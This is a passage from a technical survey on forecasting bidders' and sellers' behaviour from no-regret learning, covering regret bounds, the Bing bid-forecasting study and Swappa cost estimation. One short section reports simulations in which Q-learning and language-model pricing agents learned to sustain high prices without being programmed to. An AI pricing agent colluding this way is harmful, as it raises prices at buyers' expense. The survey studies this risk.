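The algorithm's total regret over T rounds is at most a constant multiple of k⁴(f(T) + 1) log T, where k is the number of options and f(T) is the limit on the agent's total regret. If the agent's total regret grows like √T, the algorithm's grows at most like √T log T, so its average regret per round shrinks to zero as T grows.

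Suppose the algorithm predicts option p but the agent chooses option a. The proof uses the difference between the agent's values for them, v_a − v_p, which ranges from a minimum L to a maximum U among the consistent lists. Option p beats option a only on lists where this difference is smaller than the difference in cost, c_a − c_p. Since p had the highest of k weights, it must be best for at least 1/k of the lists, so c_a − c_p cannot be very close to L. Alaei and colleagues show that it is at least 1/(8k) of the way from L to U. The agent's choice of a is evidence that v_a − v_p is at least c_a − c_p, which counts against every list where the value difference is smaller.

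If the agent has no regret, those lists drop out immediately. Otherwise they drop out gradually, like the high values in the example. The loss from the i-th wrong prediction for a given pair of options is at most a constant times k²(f(T) + 1)/i. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T is about log T, and there are fewer than k² pairs. Multiplying the k² in each loss by the number of pairs gives the k⁴ in the bound.

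One step of this proof fails for more than two options because it assumes that the size of the consistent set's cross-sections is a concave function of their position. The cross-sections of a cone, for example, grow with the square of the distance from the tip. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result about convex shapes, repairs the argument with 1/k² in place of 1/(8k). This is at least as good for up to eight options, but for more than eight it turns k⁴ into k⁶.

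The bound is also very loose. The constant in the proof is about 128, so with two options, 10,000 rounds and an agent without regret, the bound on the total loss is about 20,000. If the options are to buy or decline at prices between 0 and 1, the total loss can't exceed 10,000 even with the worst possible predictions.

The algorithm does far better than this in the buy-or-decline case. If the agent has no regret, each wrong prediction at least halves the range of possible values and adds a loss of at most half the range's previous width. The losses are at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so their total never exceeds 1.

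The algorithm can predict the agent's exact choices, with a limited number of errors, if the best option always beats the others by at least some margin δ. Each wrong prediction means that the algorithm, the agent or both missed the best option, which adds at least δ to the regret of whichever missed it. The number of wrong predictions is therefore at most their combined total regret divided by δ. In the buy-or-decline case, if the agent has no regret and the cost always differs from the value by more than 0.05, the algorithm makes at most four wrong predictions, because each one must lose more than 0.05 and a fifth could lose at most 1/32.

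### How small the loss can be

An observer predicting the agent's choices cannot avoid some loss, even if the agent makes no mistakes. Suppose that only two options are affordable in each round, a new pair every time, and that one is worth 1 and the other 0. The observer can only guess which is which, so it loses 1/2 per round on average. All k options have appeared after k/2 rounds, by which point the average total loss is k/4.

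Alaei and colleagues left open how close an algorithm could get to this limit. Later work on a more general problem, *online inverse linear optimization*, gives an answer. In this problem, each option has several known features, and the agent's payoff is a weighted sum of them with hidden weights. A learner recommends an option, then sees which one the agent chooses. The advertiser model is a special case in which each option has its own feature, with weight v_i, and all options share a cost feature, with a known weight of −1.

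*Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a map service that learns how a driver weighs travel time, traffic and turns. When the agent always chooses the best option, its algorithm keeps the learner's total loss within a multiple of d log T, where d is the number of features and T is the number of rounds. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lowered this limit to a multiple of d, which doesn't grow however long the learner runs. An AI system called Cogentic, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, found that paper's main result from a single prompt. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) then lowered the limit to a multiple of √d, the best possible rate when the vectors of weights and features have length at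 most 1.

Real agents make mistakes, and a platform is unlikely to know a limit on those mistakes in advance. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that doesn't need such a limit. Its loss relative to the agent's actual choices is at most of order d log T + √(D · d log T), where D is the agent's own total regret. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) removes the log T from this bound too.

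For k options with values between 0 and 1, Sakaue's bound is of order k + √(kD). Adding the agent's regret gives a total of order k + f(T). With ten options (k), a regret limit f(T) of 100 and a million rounds (T), k + f(T) is 110, while k⁴(f(T) + 1) log T is about 14 million.

No method can improve on k + f(T) by more than a constant factor. The k/4 example shows that a loss proportional to k is unavoidable, and a similar example shows the same for f(T). Suppose an agent buys at 0.5 in each of the first 2F rounds. It could have a value of 1 and no regret, or a value of 0 and a total regret of F. An observer who considers both equally likely loses F/2 on average, whatever they predict.

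### Using the algorithm for a rule change

Alaei and colleagues did not test their algorithm on bids, so its usefulness depends on how well the model fits a real rule change. In the model, new rules can change only the costs. This assumption holds if the options are advertising slots, because a higher reserve price raises the cost of a slot but not its value.

The algorithm can fail if the options are bids, because the value of a bid depends on how often it wins. In the earlier first-price auction, a rival bids 2, 4, 6 and 8 in turn. For an agent with a value of 10 per win, a bid of 5 wins half the time and is worth 5 a round before payment. If the platform introduces a reserve of 6, a bid of 5 never wins and costs nothing, but the algorithm would still value it at 5 a round. If the agent's other options are bids of 3, 7 and 9, the algorithm would predict that it keeps bidding 5. The platform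 can avoid this error by assuming a single value per win and recalculating how often each bid would win, as in the Bing study.

The algorithm also needs the costs under the new rules as input. These costs depend partly on how rivals respond, so the platform has to forecast them as well before a launch.

The agent may not know the new costs either. Alaei and colleagues acknowledge that advertisers learn what an ad cost only after it has run, but argue that recent costs are a good guide because costs change continuously. Recent costs are least reliable just after a rule change. Suppose an agent with a value of 0.6 has been buying at 0.4, the cost jumps to 0.8, and the agent buys twice more before it notices. With a regret allowance of 0.1, the algorithm puts the value at 0.75 or more, which rules out the true one. If the cost then drops to 0.7 and the agent declines twice, no value is consistent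 with its choices, and the algorithm cannot predict what it will do.

A larger allowance would prevent this but leave a wider range of values. A change in the agent's true value can cause the same problem, because the algorithm never discards old choices. Alaei and colleagues consider fixed values a reasonable approximation because an advertiser's profit per sale and chance of a sale tend to change slowly.

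Finally, the bound limits the total loss but not when the losses occur. Suppose an agent with a value of 0.7 and no regret has faced only costs of 0.4 and 0.8 for a million rounds. The algorithm has predicted every choice correctly, but the possible values still range from 0.4 to 0.8. If a new rule sets the cost at 0.65, the algorithm puts a weight of only 0.375 on a purchase and wrongly predicts a refusal. One earlier round at a cost of 0.6 would have prevented this mistake, because the agent would have bought, narrowing the range to 0.6–0.8 and raising the weight on a purchase at 0.65 to 0.75.

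## Forecasting Bing bids through a shift in the market

Forecasting an agent's next bid requires knowing both its value and its *update rule*, the procedure that turns past results into a new bid. Alaei and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most work on predicting bids relied on estimated values and ignored how agents learn. A year later, Noti and Syrgkanis estimated both the value and the update rule from Bing data and tested the resulting forecasts.

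The rule bidders use to update their bids can affect revenue even after they have been learning for a long time. Chen and colleagues simulated three bidders competing for two kinds of search query and kept the distribution of values the same throughout. When the bidders used exponential weights and saw what every bid would have earned, a second-price auction brought in 0.086 per ad shown and a first-price auction 0.069. When they used EXP3-IX, a related algorithm that learns only from the results of its own bids, the order reversed, with 0.051 for second price and 0.083 for first price. A platform that knew the values but guessed the wrong algorithm would have chosen the format that brought in less revenue.

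### One step of gradient descent

Noti and Syrgkanis describe the market facing a bidder in each hour with two curves. The click curve x(b) is the chance that a bid of b brings a click, and c(b) is the average cost per click. If a click is worth v, the expected profit per auction is

u(b) = (v − c(b)) · x(b).

This is the profit formula from the first section, with the payment split into a price and a number of clicks.

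Suppose a click is worth 8, each click costs half the bid, and a bid of b brings 12b/(2 + b) clicks per 100 auctions. A bid of 2 gets 6 clicks at 1 each, for a profit of 42. The best bid is 4, which gets 8 clicks at 2 each, for a profit of 48.

An agent that plays a *best response* to the last hour's market moves from 2 to 4 at once. An agent that uses *online gradient descent*, the slope-following rule from the first section, moves part of the way:

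bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + η · uₜ′(bₜ).

Here uₜ′(bₜ) is the slope at the current bid and η is the step size. At a bid of 2 the slope is 7.5, so with a step size of 0.2 the next bid is 2 + 0.2 × 7.5 = 3.5.

### Estimating the value first, then the step size

Regret depends on the bids and the two curves, not on the algorithm that chose the bids, so Noti and Syrgkanis could estimate each bidder's value before considering its update rule. They used the quantal-regret estimate, which was steadier on their data than the minimum-regret estimate.

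Once the analyst has a value, the slope at every past bid follows from the curves. The best step size is the one that brings η times the slope closest to the actual changes in the bid. For gradient descent, least squares gives

η = Σ (bₜ₊₁ − bₜ) · uₜ′(bₜ) / Σ uₜ′(bₜ)².

If the slopes in three hours were 5, −2 and 1, and the bid changed by 0.9, −0.5 and 0.3, the step size is 5.8/30, or about 0.19.

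Among bidders whose bid changes averaged at least one cent, nearly all tended to move their bids in the direction of the slope. When the regression gave a negative step size, Noti and Syrgkanis dropped the minus sign. This is questionable because the bidder is then forecast to move in the opposite direction from the one in its log. A step size of zero would have fitted the past bids better.

An error in the estimated value also distorts the estimated step size. Suppose the agent in the example has settled at its best bid of 4, but the analyst thinks a click is worth 10 instead of 8. The analyst calculates a slope of 1.33 and expects the bid to rise. Since the bid stays where it is, the regression gives a step size close to zero, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the agent hardly responds to the market.

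### Thousands of bidders over two weeks

The data covered 13 high-volume keywords over two weeks, with bids averaged by the hour. Noti and Syrgkanis used one keyword to develop their methods and tested them on the other 12. They kept only bidders who were active in at least 100 hours, had won the top slot at least once and had changed their bids in both the training and the test period. This left several thousand bidders and excluded those who set a bid and leave it alone.

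The click and cost curves came from Genie, Microsoft's replay system, which reran each auction with the bid multiplied by each of 12 factors between 0.1 and 5. The researchers then fitted smooth curves of the same form as those in the example. With these curves, the slope of the profit curve falls steadily as the bid rises, the condition under which gradient descent is known to have low regret.

Analysts who use curves from the platform's own software also don't need to specify the pricing rule. An outside analyst has to guess it, and a wrong guess can increase the error in the inferred values. When Chen and colleagues treated simulated first-price bids as second-price bids, the average error rose from 0.08 to 0.25, for values spread evenly between 0.25 and 2.25.

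Noti and Syrgkanis compared six update rules with four machine-learning methods that used only past bids. One of the four was Prophet, a forecasting tool from Facebook that fits trends and repeating cycles. The table gives each method's average error in forecasting a whole series of hourly bids, as a fraction of the actual bid and excluding outliers.

| Method | Basis for the next bid | Error, stable conditions | Error, night to day |
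|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Current bid and slope of profit | 0.120 | 0.165 |
| Damped best response | Best reply to the last hour, with a penalty for large moves | 0.118 | 0.173 |
| Regularized leader | Best reply to past hours, weighted towards recent ones, with a penalty for high bids | 0.152 | 0.172 |
| Follow the leader | Best reply to all past hours together | 0.238 | 0.168 |
| Half step | Midpoint of the current bid and the best response | 0.253 | 0.177 |
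| Best response | Best reply to the last hour | 0.274 | 0.197 |
| Random forest | Last two bids | 0.104 | 0.203 |
| Linear model | Last two bids | 0.107 | 0.221 |
| Prophet | Trends and cycles in past bids | 0.114 | 0.191 |
| Neural network | Last two bids | 0.117 | 0.226 |

### When the market stays the same

In the first test, each method learned from the first 90% of a bidder's hours and forecast the remaining 10%, about 20 hours on average. The random forest and the linear model were more accurate than gradient descent, and these differences were statistically significant. Best response did much worse than all three.

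The researchers also tested one-step forecasts, which use the actual bids up to the previous hour. Gradient descent, the linear model and the neural network all had an error of 0.080, compared with 0.085 for the random forest and 0.101 for Prophet. Only Prophet was significantly worse than the others.

Past bids predict future bids well enough when conditions are stable. Noti and Syrgkanis did not report the error from repeating the last bid, which is what gradient descent does with a step size of zero. So we can't tell how much the slope of the profit curve contributed to the one-step forecasts.

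### Training on night bids, testing on day bids

The second test used days on which a bidder bid significantly more between 10am and 9pm than at night. There were 762 such days, from 260 bidders. The methods learned only from the night bids and then forecast the 12 daytime hours. Night bids averaged 85% of the 24-hour level and day bids 115%, so a forecast that stayed at the night level would be about 26% too low.

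The example shows why the curves help. Suppose more competition during the day raises the bid needed to get half of the available clicks from 2 to 9. The agent's best bid then rises from 4 to 6. A model that has seen only bids of 4 will still forecast 4, while gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 gives 4.40 after one hour and 5.80 after twelve.

On the Bing data, gradient descent had an error of 0.165 over the series. This was significantly lower than the error of Prophet, the best machine-learning method, at 0.191, and lower than that of best response, at 0.197. But the other rules with memory or damping had errors between 0.168 and 0.177, and their confidence intervals overlapped with that of gradient descent. The results therefore support gradual adjustment over immediate best response, but they don't show which gradual rule the bidders used.

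In the one-step version, the error was 0.086 for gradient descent, 0.092 for the neural network, 0.104 for the linear model, 0.106 for the random forest and 0.133 for Prophet. Gradient descent's advantage over the neural network and the linear model was not statistically significant.

### What the forecaster already knew

The update rules used information that a platform would not have before a rule change. To forecast the bid at 3pm, they used the click and cost curves from 2pm that day, even when forecasting a whole series. Genie replays logged bids, as Bayir and colleagues describe, so the 2pm curves reflect rivals' actual bids at 2pm, including any reaction to the change in the market.

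Before launching new rules, a platform would have to generate these curves itself. It could apply the new rules to the latest bids, use each agent's update rule to forecast its next bid, recalculate the curves and repeat. An error in one agent's forecast would affect the curves for all its rivals. Noti and Syrgkanis did not test such forecasts.

Adding points and slopes from the click and cost curves to the last two bids gave the machine-learning methods the same information as gradient descent. In the night-to-day test, this turned the neural network from the worst method into the best machine-learning method, with an error only slightly above that of gradient descent. Most of gradient descent's original advantage over the network therefore came from having market information. In stable conditions, the extra information either made no difference or made the predictions slightly worse.

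The choice of test days also favoured models that predict a response. The researchers selected days on which bids had risen, so the test left out bidders who faced a similar daytime market and did not react. A method that predicted increases for everyone would not have been penalised for its errors on those bidders. The test also withheld all daytime bids from training, although a real platform would have them. Prophet, which is designed to find daily cycles, therefore had no full day of bids to learn from.

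The reason the bids rose is also unclear. In the model, a click has the same value day and night, so the whole increase is attributed to the market. But a firm that takes orders by phone may bid more during the day because a click is worth more when it can answer calls.

Hartline's January 2026 review goes further than the test does when it says the method is better than classical econometric methods at predicting "counterfactual behavior, e.g., when the supply changes". The auction rules stayed the same, and the researchers chose the days by looking at bids, not supply. (A later section covers forecasts tested on real rule changes.) The only classical method in the comparison was best response, using values estimated from regret, so the study did not test equilibrium inversion with the values that method would have inferred.

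The comparison with best response is still informative because both methods had the same curves and values, although gradient descent also had the advantage of a step size fitted to each bidder's past. If a platform can predict how the market will look under new rules, this result gives it reason to expect bids to approach their new level over several hours instead of jumping there.

### Bidders who also want to be seen

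The profit formula assumes that an advertiser cares only about clicks and what they cost. Noti and Syrgkanis also tried a payoff for bidders who aim for a certain *visibility*, the number of clicks they get as a share of the most they could get at any bid. They added to the profit the term

½ · α · (vis(b) − vis₀)²,

where vis(b) is the visibility at a bid of b, vis₀ is the target and α is the strength of the preference. In their paper α is never negative, so the term as printed rewards bidders for being far from their target. The sign was presumably meant to be negative.

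If the sign is negative, a preference for visibility can lead an analyst to overestimate the value of a click. In the earlier example, the most profitable bid is 4, which gets 8 of 12 possible clicks, a visibility of 67%. If the agent has a target of 90% and α is 100, it raises its bid to about 4.55, which lowers its profit from 48 to 47.7. An analyst who assumes that this bid maximizes profit will conclude that a click is worth 9.7 instead of 8.

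The forecast can be more accurate than the inferred value it is based on. If the platform then doubles the cost per click at every bid, the analyst will predict a bid of 2.84, and the agent will bid 3. The forecast is 5% too low, although the inferred value was 21% too high.

On the Bing data, adding the visibility term reduced gradient descent's average error in stable conditions from 0.120 to 0.108, and its median error from 0.093 to 0.078. Forecasts improved for 68% of bidders. The error fell by over 30% for more than a quarter of bidders and rose by more than 10% for 13%. Noti and Syrgkanis consider this strong evidence that advertisers value having their ads seen as well as clicked.

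The improvement on new bids suggests that the usual formula leaves something out, but what is missing may not be a preference for visibility. The researchers chose each bidder's α and target to minimize the same percentage error they used to score the forecasts. They estimated the values in a different way, so the extra term may partly correct for errors in those values. They reported no night-to-day results for this version, so it is not known whether the term helps when the market changes.

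### Other ways to separate payoffs from learning

Noti and Syrgkanis published their study at the Web Conference in 2021, and Hartline's review mentions no replication of it. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have worked on a similar problem. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), an observer sees an agent's successive policies and looks for the reward that explains each change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) requires only the agent's states and actions, but assumes that the observer knows the agent's step size.

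Without an assumption like this, the observer cannot tell the step size apart from the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving the step size gives the same updates. This problem does not arise with auction data, because payments fix the scale in money. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider learners without a specified update rule, assuming only that their behaviour approaches a Boltzmann-rational policy over time.

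A newer method forecasts the response to payoffs that were not in the training data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff-Aware Prediction of Population Game Dynamics*, model a large group of agents, such as video creators choosing what kind of content to make. If there are two kinds, the share of creators who make the first kind changes at a rate equal to the difference in payoff between the two kinds times a measure of responsiveness. This measure works like a step size, but can depend on the current shares. With more kinds of content, it becomes a matrix, because some switches between kinds are harder than others. A neural network learns the matrix from past behaviour, and the analyst then applies it to the new payoffs.

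Wang and colleagues prove that forecasts over short intervals are accurate if the responsiveness stays the same and the past payoffs cover the new ones. For example, if past rules changed only the rewards for music and sports videos, the data may not show how creators would respond to a bonus for cooking videos.

In one experiment, the method learned from simulated players of rock-paper-scissors and then forecast how they would play once every winning move became a losing one. Its error over the whole forecast was 0.021, compared with 0.141 for the next best method. All the methods were given the new payoffs, so this advantage came from the structure of the model. However, the new payoffs were the old ones with the signs reversed, which makes the coverage condition easy to meet.

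The method also had the lowest error on trending YouTube videos from ten countries, learning from some countries and forecasting the others. The researchers estimated the payoffs from user engagement, and YouTube did not introduce a new reward rule during the test. The method takes payoffs as known, so a platform would have to estimate advertisers' values before applying it to an auction.

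## Pricing algorithms on Swappa: recovering a range of hidden costs

The methods for Bing and Google assume that each advertiser has one fixed value per click or per option. A shop that sells many items has a different hidden cost for each. Lomys and Magnolfi (2024), in *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, extend the low-regret approach to this case by recovering the distribution of an agent's hidden costs or values instead of a single number. They apply the method to sellers on Swappa, an online marketplace for used smartphones.

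### Two sellers with changing costs

Their running example has two sellers. In each round, each seller learns its own cost c for that round and charges either 4 or 8. A buyer may choose either seller or buy nothing. A seller that charges p while its rival charges q makes a sale with probability

s(p, q) = e^(−p/3) / (1 + e^(−p/3) + e^(−q/3)),

so its expected profit is s(p, q) · (p − c). The table gives this profit for three different costs.

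| Cost | Charges 4, rival charges 4 | Charges 8, rival charges 4 | Charges 4, rival charges 8 | Charges 8, rival charges 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.518 | 0.365 | 0.593 | 0.427 |
| 2 | 0.345 | 0.313 | 0.395 | 0.366 |
| 3 | 0.173 | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.305 |

A seller does better charging 4 when its cost is low and 8 when its cost is high. The cost above which 8 becomes the better price is 2.27 if the rival charges 4, and 2.22 if the rival charges 8.

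Lomys and Magnolfi measure regret separately for each cost. For the rounds in which a seller's cost was 3, for example, they compare its profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price in all of them. Suppose the seller charged 4 in half of those rounds, against a rival who always charged 4. Its average regret would be (0.261 − 0.173)/2 = 0.044 per round.

In the simulation, both sellers use *regret matching*, which picks each price with probability proportional to the seller's regret for not having always charged it. Over 10,000 rounds, the regrets shrank towards zero.

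### What vanishing regret implies about average play

As the first section explained, a record of play forms a coarse correlated equilibrium if and only if no player has regret. Lomys and Magnolfi prove a version of this for agents with private information, such as their costs. Imagine a mediator who draws a cost and a price for each seller and tells the sellers only their own costs. Each seller can then let the mediator set its price or commit to a fixed price instead. The distribution the mediator draws from is a *Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium* if it meets two conditions:

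1. Costs occur with their true probabilities.
2. Whatever its cost, no seller would gain by committing to a fixed price.

The theorem is that regret vanishes at every cost if and only if average play approaches the set of these equilibria. The argument uses counts of how often each combination of prices and costs occurs. In the basic model, costs are drawn afresh each round from the same distribution, so condition 1 holds in the long run whatever the sellers do. For condition 2, the gain from committing to a fixed price p′ at cost c, calculated from these counts, is the seller's regret for not having always charged p′ when its cost was c. So no commitment is profitable if and only if all these regrets vanish.

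Average play approaches the set but may never settle on one point in it. An analyst therefore cannot assume, as standard statistical methods do, that the log is a sample from a single fixed distribution.

### From prices to a set of possible costs

The analyst sees the prices but not the costs, so half of the record is missing. Lomys and Magnolfi take one candidate distribution of costs at a time and check whether any way of filling in the missing half would make sense. The completed record must match the logged prices, and its costs must follow the candidate distribution. For every seller, cost c and alternative price p′, it must also satisfy

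average of [ s(p′, q)(p′ − c) − s(p, q)(p − c) ] ≤ ε,

where the average counts rounds with a different cost as zero and ε is the regret the analyst allows. These requirements are all linear in the unknown frequencies, so a linear program can check a candidate in about 0.4 seconds. The researchers checked 10,000 candidates.

Several candidate cost distributions usually pass. For example, if a seller without regret charged 8 in 78% of rounds, its cost was above roughly 2.24 in 78% of rounds. A normal distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 fits this, and so does one with a mean of 2.62 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the seller can choose from more than two prices, the log gives more cutoffs, which rule out more candidates.

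### How much regret to allow

Agents that are still learning have some regret, so setting ε to zero could exclude the true costs. Nekipelov and colleagues left regret unknown and recovered pairs of value and regret. Lomys and Magnolfi instead calculate an allowance from how fast low-regret algorithms are known to learn. In their most cautious version, expected regret at a given cost is at most

K · √(φ ln k / N),

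where K is the largest possible difference in profit, φ is the probability of that cost, k is the number of prices and N is the number of rounds.

This limits average regret, but regret in a particular run could be higher. By Markov's inequality, the chance that regret exceeds 200 times its average is at most 1 in 200. Two sellers with five possible costs each have ten regrets to check. If the allowance for each regret is 200 times the bound, the chance that any of them exceeds that allowance is at most 10/200, or 5%. The candidates that pass then form a 95% confidence region.

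Such a large allowance requires a lot of data. Lomys and Magnolfi simulated sellers who had five possible prices and whose costs had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. After 500,000 rounds, the confidence region still included standard deviations as high as 9.3. After 4 million rounds, it included only means between 2.83 and 3.15 and standard deviations between 0.83 and 1.61.

The sellers' actual regrets averaged about a tenth of the theoretical bound. With an allowance based on these regrets, 100,000 rounds were enough to locate both numbers precisely. A platform could run similar simulations to choose a smaller allowance, but it would have to guess which algorithms its agents use.

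The theoretical bound is slightly too optimistic. Lomys and Magnolfi state it for sellers that see only what their chosen prices earned, but they use the standard formula for sellers that see what every price would have earned. Standard guarantees for sellers with the more limited feedback are weaker by a factor of about √k for k prices, or 2.2 for five.

Assuming that agents have low swap regret would shrink the set of equilibria. But swap regret falls more slowly, so the analyst would have to allow for more of it, and the resulting range of costs might not be narrower.

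### Used phones on Swappa

Lomys and Magnolfi collected iPhone listings from Swappa every day from July to December 2023. This gave them 259,102 daily prices from 4,980 sellers, which they used to estimate the chance of a sale at different prices. They then estimated costs for the two largest sellers, which had 33,019 of these prices. Both are companies that buy, refurbish and resell phones.

To compare different phones, they subtracted a reference price from each listing price. The reference was the price at Decluttr, which resells used phones itself, for the same model, storage and condition. They sorted the differences into five levels, which served as the seller's possible prices. The daily chance of a sale ranged from about 0.5% to 10%, depending on the seller's price and its competitors' prices.

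The two sellers had far too few observations for the cautious bound. Lomys and Magnolfi instead assumed that competitors' prices vary randomly around a fixed pattern and that a seller can work out what each price would have earned. Regret then shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so a hundred times as much data reduces it by a factor of 100, compared with 10 under the cautious bound. Under these assumptions, competitors also do not react to the seller, so the application uses little of the game theory.

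The table shows the estimates. A *markup* is the price minus the seller's cost. Gazelle, like Decluttr, buys phones and resells them on its own website.

| | Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Gazelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost, compared with reference price | $56–$84 lower | $62–$91 lower | – |
| Average markup, all phones | $21–$45 | $25–$51 | – |
| iPhone 13, 128 GB, mint | $29–$53 | $42–$69 | $82–$136 |
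| iPhone 12, 64 GB, good | $52–$76 | $37–$63 | $84–$114 |
| iPhone 11, 64 GB, good | $52–$76 | $32–$58 | $58–$83 |

Average markups on Swappa were therefore between $21 and $51 per phone, on an average sale price of $506. Gazelle's markups were higher on the iPhone 12 and 13, but its range for the iPhone 11 overlaps with Seller 1's. The researchers calculated Gazelle's costs as the price it pays for a phone plus 10% to 30% for shipping, testing and other expenses, based on industry estimates.

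They also tried weaker assumptions about competitors and about what sellers can observe. Under these assumptions, the theoretical allowance was too large to be useful, so they scaled it down by the ratio of actual to theoretical regret in their simulations. The estimated costs fell by $8 to $12, which would raise the markups by the same amount.

### What the markups depend on

Lomys and Magnolfi assumed the two sellers ran low-regret algorithms. They chose large sellers because these were the most likely to use pricing software, but they did not know what software the sellers used, if any. They also had no record of the sellers' true costs to compare with the estimates.

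The ranges are probably too narrow because the method treats each daily price as a decision with a new, independent cost. The 33,019 daily prices came from only 3,207 listings, and what a seller paid for a phone does not change from day to day.

The model also treats each day as the only chance to sell. Suppose a seller paid $400 for a phone and expects to get $450 for it within a few weeks. Selling today means giving up that later sale, so the seller will price the phone as if it cost nearly $450. The method would then overestimate the seller's cost and underestimate the markup. Gazelle's markups are based on what it pays for a phone, so they don't have this problem. This difference could explain part of the gap between the two platforms.

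To compare phone models, the method also assumes that each seller's costs, relative to the reference price, follow the same distribution for every phone, whether it sells for $300 or $1,000. The differences between phone models in the table therefore come entirely from prices.

### From costs to a forecast for a new fee

Lomys and Magnolfi note that a platform could use the cost estimates to simulate new designs, but they did not do so themselves. The two-seller game shows what such a forecast would involve.

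Suppose each seller has a single fixed cost and the log shows both always charging 4. If they have no regret, each cost is at most 2.27, so the log is consistent with both costs being 1 or both being 2. The platform plans to charge sellers a fee of 0.5 per sale, which has the same effect as raising their costs by 0.5. If both costs are 1, both sellers keep charging 4, and the platform collects 0.17 a round. If both costs are 2, both sellers switch to 8 and make fewer sales, so the platform collects only 0.06 a round.

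Even knowing the costs exactly may not give a precise forecast. If both sellers' costs are 1.75, the fee raises them to 2.25. Each seller's best price is then 4 if its rival charges 4, and 8 if its rival charges 8. The sellers could both charge 4, both charge 8, or alternate together between the two, all without regret, so the forecast still ranges from 0.06 to 0.17.

This is the problem of several equilibria from the section on equilibrium inversion, but low regret allows even more outcomes, such as the alternating pattern. Sellers that start at 4 and adjust gradually would probably stay there, but the platform can't rely on this unless it knows their update rules. Otherwise, it can only bound the outcome, using a linear program like the one for auctions in the first section.

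### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

The most serious objection to the method is that pricing software may not have low regret. In the two-seller game, a seller with a cost of 2 earns more by charging 4 than by charging 8, whatever its rival charges. But if both sellers have this cost, each earns 0.366 when both charge 8 and 0.345 when both charge 4. Software that remembers the last round can learn to sustain the higher price by cutting its own price after its rival does.

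Hartline reviews simulations in which Q-learning agents learned to do this without being programmed to. Pricing agents built on language models have also sustained high prices. In other simulations, high prices resulted from a statistical mistake. Q-learning agents that saw only the results of their own prices charged more than competitive sellers would, while agents that saw what every price would have earned did not.

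As the section on Bing showed, an analyst who assumes no regret can mistake such prices for a sign of high costs. Here the analyst would infer costs of at least 2.22 instead of 2. Suppose the platform considers hiding sellers' past prices from each other. The sellers could then no longer punish each other's price cuts, so both would have a reason to drop to 4. But the analyst would forecast no change, because sellers with the inferred costs might well charge 8 anyway.

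Each seller's regret in this example is only about 0.03 a round. Allowing for that much regret would keep the true cost in the range, but the analyst could not tell colluding sellers from competitive ones that are still learning.

Lomys and Magnolfi reply that their method is mainly for decentralised markets with many sellers. They accept that collusion is a major concern when few agents compete, but cite research in which even reinforcement-learning agents failed to sustain high prices in decentralised settings. Swappa fits this description fairly well. According to the paper's revenue figures, the two largest sellers made about 6% of sales and the top fifteen about 15%. The reply is less reassuring for advertising auctions, because a keyword may have only three regular bidders even on a platform with thousands of advertisers.

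Low regret does not guarantee competitive prices either, because a seller can exploit a low-regret rival (as described in the first section) at buyers' expense. This is partly why Hartline prefers low swap regret as a standard for competitive behaviour.

### How much data a set of payoffs needs

*Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) studies how many observations an analyst needs to estimate the whole set of payoffs consistent with the observed play. In its model, two players keep using the same pair of randomized strategies, which form a Nash equilibrium, and the analyst sees only their actions.

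If the equilibrium is assumed to be exact, some games would require an unlimited number of observations. Suppose a seller always charges 8 against a rival who also always charges 8. The analyst can conclude only that 8 is at least as profitable as 4. But if the seller charges 4 once in a million rounds, the two prices must be equally profitable in an exact equilibrium, and far fewer payoffs meet that condition. A log of a few thousand rounds would almost certainly look the same in both cases.

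The problem becomes solvable if players use each of their chosen actions with at least some minimum probability. The analyst first needs enough rounds to see every such action. For an action with a probability of 1%, about 300 rounds give a 95% chance of seeing it. The analyst also needs a number of rounds proportional to

(n + log(1/δ)) / η²,

where n is the number of actions per player, η is the permitted error in the payoffs and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. Making the estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as much data.

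Allowing the players a little regret also makes the problem solvable, because a rare action no longer proves that two options are equally good. But the amount of data needed is roughly inversely proportional to the allowance, so cutting the allowance from 0.1 to 0.01 can require ten times as many observations. These results assume fixed strategies, so they do not directly apply to agents that keep changing their play as they learn.

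An analyst who needs a single estimate instead of a set can choose the payoffs that imply the least regret, as in the Bing study. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) does this for a whole market by minimizing total regret, the sum of what each player could have gained by changing only its own action. A common alternative uses only the slope of each player's profit at the observed action, which should be zero at an optimum unless the action is at a limit. With noisy data, this method can give poor forecasts because it can fit profit curves that are almost flat, whose slopes are close to zero everywhere.

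The researchers compared the two methods on 50 simulated games in which 20 firms chose how much to sell in seven markets. Each method learned from 20 observations per game and then forecast the equilibrium under new demand conditions. Both were nearly perfect without noise. Once the noise exceeded about 5% of the firms' output, the slope method's error rose sharply, and more data made the error worse. The least-regret method's error rose much more slowly and fell with more data.

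The noise in this test was random, so the test does not show how the method would handle a consistent bias such as collusion. The new demand conditions also came from the same range as the old ones, and the rules of the market stayed the same.

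## Actual rule changes: what was forecast and what bidders did

In 2008, Yahoo inferred advertisers' values from their bids in its search auctions, used those values to calculate new reserve prices, and tested the new prices on hundreds of thousands of keywords. Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2023), in *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, report that revenue rose substantially. The procedure and the first detailed results are in a 2009 draft of the same paper.

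### How Yahoo chose its new reserve prices

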